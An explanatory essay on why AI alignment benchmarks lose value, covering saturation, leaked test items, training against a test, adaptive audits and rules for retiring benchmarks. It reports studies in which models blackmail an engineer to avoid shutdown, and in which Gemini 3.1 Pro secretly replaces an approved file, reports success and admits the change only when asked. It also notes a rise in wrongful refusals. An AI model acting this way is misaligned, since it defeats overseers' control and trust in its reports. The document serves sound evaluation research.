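An alignment benchmark is a fixed set of situations with a rule for scoring how a model behaves in them. It ages because the models change, whereas a jailbreak detector ages because attackers change what they send. Keeping the set fixed lets developers compare new models with older ones. But a better score may mean that the new model is safer, that the test was in its training data, or that its developer trained it on the failure the test measures. Eventually nearly every model may score close to the maximum while still behaving badly in situations the test doesn't cover.

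### Nearly perfect scores

OpenAI tests whether its models produce forbidden content, such as hate speech or illicit advice, when a user asks for it. An automated grader measures the share of answers that follow OpenAI's rules. In an early system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), OpenAI wrote that its recent models did very well on the standard set of requests and added a harder set. In the card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI called the standard set "relatively saturated" and said it planned to stop publishing it. The replacement, Production Benchmarks, uses harder conversations that resemble real use.

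A perfect score on an alignment benchmark could mean that the model is safe or that the requests are too easy. A harder set of the same kind can help to separate the two, because a safe model should do well on that too. The size of the set also limits what a perfect score can show. If a model breaks no rules in 1,000 requests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 3,000 failures in a million such requests.

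The new set has its own bias, which favors newer models over those that supplied its cases. OpenAI explains in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant that it built the set around cases its existing models didn't yet handle well. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 2,000 of 100,000 conversations, with no more overlap than chance would produce. On a benchmark made from the old model's 2,000 failures, the old model fails every case and the new one fails about 40, although the two are equally safe. Real models share many more of their failures, so the actual bias is smaller than in this example.

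Scores on the standard set and on Production Benchmarks can't form one series, since the average drops when the requests get harder. Even within one set, the older models may change. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch.

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded acceptably to 99.78% of the requests in Anthropic's test of plainly harmful requests, which left little room to measure improvement. Anthropic (2026) added harder tests of the model's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

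Saturation can also make a worrying score hard to interpret. Anthropic tests whether a model could run an online influence campaign, using a version it trained to be helpful but not to refuse. For Claude Mythos 5.1, that version scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. This is reasonable, but a reassuring score on a saturated test deserves the same caution.

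### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They took the scores of the five best models on each one and asked whether the gap between first and fifth was larger than chance would explain. With s₁ and s₅ for those two scores and n for the number of test items, their index S is

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

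R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²).

S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 93%. Then SE is 0.075, R is 0.27 and S is 0.93. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". They found 29 benchmarks at 0.7 or above, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

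The count of 29 depends heavily on dividing by √n in the standard error, where the usual formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that the few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. With n, the benchmark in the example would have an S of 0.24, which counts as low. When they tried n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five categories, although their order changed little. The ranking from most to least saturated is therefore much more reliable than the count.

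The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. Five models that all score about 30% produce a high S, even though the test is far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that combined several factors. The other was size, with larger benchmarks being less saturated. Some of the relationship with size comes from how the index is calculated, because the same gap counts for more when n is larger.

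Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on privacy alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents and agent tasks, so the findings are only indirect evidence about tests of conduct.

### Test items in the training data

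Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include published benchmarks and discussions of them. A model that has read a test may give the approved answer without behaving that way in other situations. (It may also recognize the test, a separate problem covered earlier.)

The most direct way to check whether higher benchmark scores mean a safer model is to write new items of the same kind. Suppose last year's model passes 90% of both the published and the new items, while this year's passes 98% of the published items and 90% of the new ones. The new model has improved only on items it could have seen, whereas a safer model would have improved on both sets. Testers need the older model's scores on both sets to rule out that the new items are harder.

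Testers can also use models trained before a test came out, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did in *Teaching Claude Why* when they studied the blackmail test described below.

These checks are easier if developers publish results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that average scores can't separate real progress from saturation or leaked items. It cites RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce toxic text, as a benchmark that outlived its usefulness. By 2023 the test could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but it was still widely used after 2024.

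### Training against the failure

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model worked as a company's agent. Anthropic deliberately designed them so that the model could reach its goal only by doing harm, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models from across the industry often chose the harmful action.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They generated thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and a tempting unethical way to reach it, and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation. They also tried something quite different, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The last column is the average rate of misbehavior over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime):

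| Training data | Amount, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that more often gave ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models scored about the same on the test but differed on a separate automated audit. Training on scenarios like those in the test didn't reduce misbehavior on the audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training against the test is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

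The same thing happened with a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other released model with this training, so it would be misleading to compare either model's blackmail rate with that of a model without it.

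Exposing this problem requires a test that the developer didn't use in training and that differs from the training examples in more than wording. Readers also need to know which tests meet those conditions. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had constructed after training, and how a test that tempts the model to misbehave was related to the training. The revision adds that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

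### Failures the old test doesn't cover

By 2026, Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures. They invented situations in which an agent could do harm, ran them on current models, read the transcripts and refined the situations that produced interesting behavior. They describe four failures: secretly changing code, helping a user commit fraud, mislabeling transcripts to influence what happens next, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

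In the code scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that will remove certain internal signals from a model, and the project leader overrules the objection. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load a file from temporary storage without checking it. Gemini put a file of zeros there, so the experiment ran for three hours and changed nothing, and then reported success. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

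Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. These are four of them:

| Model | Interfered secretly | Interfered and told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |

A model can evidently score well on the blackmail test and still misbehave in other ways. The models may have been prone to both blackmail and sabotage all along, so the results don't show that safety training turned one into the other. To find out, testers would have to run the new scenario on the same model before and after the training.

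The table can't rank the models either. A model that never secretly interfered in twenty runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. A more serious problem is that Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a model with a low rate may be safer, or the scenario may lack the detail that would have triggered interference in that model.

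The new tests therefore can't continue the old series. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 22% to 1% on the blackmail test and related tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95% for interference of either kind in the new code scenario, but these figures measure different behavior in different models.

### New conversations for every model

Some tests avoid fixed items by having one language model improvise a test for another. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main method, describes how this works:

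1. People write about 1,150 short descriptions of scenarios.
2. An investigator model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It writes the instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools.
3. If a conversation leads nowhere, the investigator can rewind it and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the behavior on about 30 scales, covering safety, honesty and character among other things.

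Each model goes through 2,300 sessions, about two per description. The conversations depend on what the model does, so no two models get quite the same test. A model can't pass by memorizing the conversations, and the investigator can probe any weakness it finds, much as an adaptive attack does.

Improvised conversations make comparisons between models less precise. When two models answer the same 2,300 questions, testers can compare them question by question, so differences in difficulty cancel out. With improvised conversations, testers can compare only averages. If each model has 2,300 sessions and misbehaves in about 5% of them, a difference of less than about 1.3 percentage points could be chance, even if all the sessions are independent.

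The averages are comparable only if the descriptions, the investigator and the judge stay the same. A better investigator will find more misbehavior in an unchanged model, making it look less safe than before. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a public auditing tool that works in a similar way, added 70 scenarios and made the simulated situations more realistic. Either change could shift the scores. After such an update, testers have to rerun older models on the new version or keep the old version for comparison. Kutasov and colleagues did the latter, scoring all their experimental models on an older version of Anthropic's audit.

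Anthropic tends to report audit results as comparisons. It wrote that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. A comparison like this stays informative longer than an absolute rate, provided all the models were tested on the same version of the audit.

Improvised tests can also age. The conversations are new, but the descriptions they are based on stay the same until somebody rewrites them. Petri's descriptions are public, so a developer could generate training data from them, as Kutasov and colleagues did for the blackmail test.

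### Who keeps a benchmark up to date

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people between November 2025 and January 2026 who had built safety benchmarks. Four worked in industry and one at a university. Their benchmarks covered topics such as mental health, bias and toxicity.

The interviewers wanted to talk about concept drift, such as online communities inventing new code words for eating disorders. The developers agreed that this happens but kept returning to leaked items and saturation, probably because they ran into those problems more often. One said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone. He estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset he publishes and treats building benchmarks as ongoing work.

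He was the only one of the five who updated his benchmark regularly. The others hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One had meant to, but never learned whether anybody was using the benchmark and so had little reason to continue. Another needed fresh data that were difficult to get. None of the developers mentioned an outside body that pays for upkeep, so the cost falls on whoever built the benchmark. (For VB100, the antivirus vendors pay.)

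The developers in industry didn't use published benchmarks for their safety decisions. They relied on internal tests that drew on user logs, user feedback and people trying to provoke failures. One developer described these tests as constantly adapting. A company has the data and the incentive to keep such tests current, but outsiders rarely see them. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information on who uses which benchmark and pass it back to the developers.

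Five people recruited through professional networks and social media can't show how common any of this is, but the explanation is plausible. It resembles the WildList's trouble with volunteers who had stopped reporting.

### Rules for retiring a benchmark

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose rules for ending the use of a benchmark on current and future models. They give seven reasons for doing so:

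1. **Saturation.** Scores are near the limit, so further gains reveal little.
2. **Contamination.** Models have memorized test items.
3. **Statistical bias.** The mix of cases lets a model score well by favoring the commonest answer.
4. **Annotation errors.** Too many of the "correct" answers are wrong. In a widely used knowledge test, reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.
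5. **Task obsolescence.** The task no longer matters or models have effectively solved it.
6. **Invalidated assumptions.** The test simplifies something that has since become important.
7. **Semantic drift.** The meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

The procedure has three stages. First, the benchmark's developers regularly assess it against these criteria, follow published criticism and ask users for comments. Second, if they decide to act, they write a report that gives the reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on how to read old results. Finally, they notify users through the channels where they first published the benchmark and mark it as deprecated in catalogs.

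Developers can deprecate part of a benchmark by removing leaked items or correcting wrong answers and publishing the result under a new version number. If the task itself is obsolete, they usually have to retire the whole benchmark. If the developers have run out of money or don't respond, a government agency or an industry panel can deprecate the benchmark instead, but it has to offer an appeal with a contact person and a deadline. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and that companies selling models in the EU update their model documentation when the list changes.

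The sample deprecation report describes real flaws in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, although the deprecation itself is fictional. Reviewers had discarded 68.3% of the tasks they examined because of vague instructions, unfair grading or other faults. The report gives users six months to move to SWE-bench Verified, which contains only tasks that passed the review. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI has since found that this version also rejects some correct solutions, and that scores on it increasingly reflect exposure to the same code in training.

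San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds, such as how many leaked items are too many. This leaves room for judgment but also for delay, and they argue that AI companies have little incentive to retire a benchmark that makes their models look good. Age alone is not one of their reasons for retiring a benchmark, so one that nobody has checked for three years stays in use. VB100 certificates avoided this problem because they lapsed unless the product had recently passed the test.

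The list also lacks a criterion for the problem that Kutasov and colleagues found. Training on newly written scenarios of the same type was enough to make the blackmail test lose its value, even without a leak of the test scenarios. Contamination, in the sense of memorized items, wouldn't cover this. San Joaquin and colleagues expect others to add criteria, and one for this problem would be a good addition for alignment tests.

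### Why keep an old test

Saturation is a good reason to stop using a test to rank the best models, but less of a reason to stop running it, because a test on which every model does well is sensitive to drops in performance. If every recent model scores 99% on 1,000 items and the next one scores 97%, the difference is about three times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rate 158 benchmarks by how well they separate models, how much room for improvement is left and how many capable models have reported results. They recommend using saturated benchmarks as basic sanity checks.

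In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did almost perfectly on harmful requests, but it wrongly refused 0.23% of harmless ones, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Although still low, the rate had more than quadrupled. Anthropic would have missed this increase if it had dropped the harmless requests because models nearly always answered them.

Keeping an old test in use also preserves a series of comparable results. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends tracking a fixed panel of models over time, with their versions locked. This would let researchers see whether behavior is improving over several generations, which they can't do if each generation gets a new test. The test items and the grader also have to stay fixed, and developers have to keep the items out of training. Even then, the series covers only the behavior that the test's designers thought of at the start.

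OpenAI can keep running its standard set internally after it stops publishing the results. But outsiders would lose the series, which gives them an easy way to notice when a new model is worse at something its predecessors did well.
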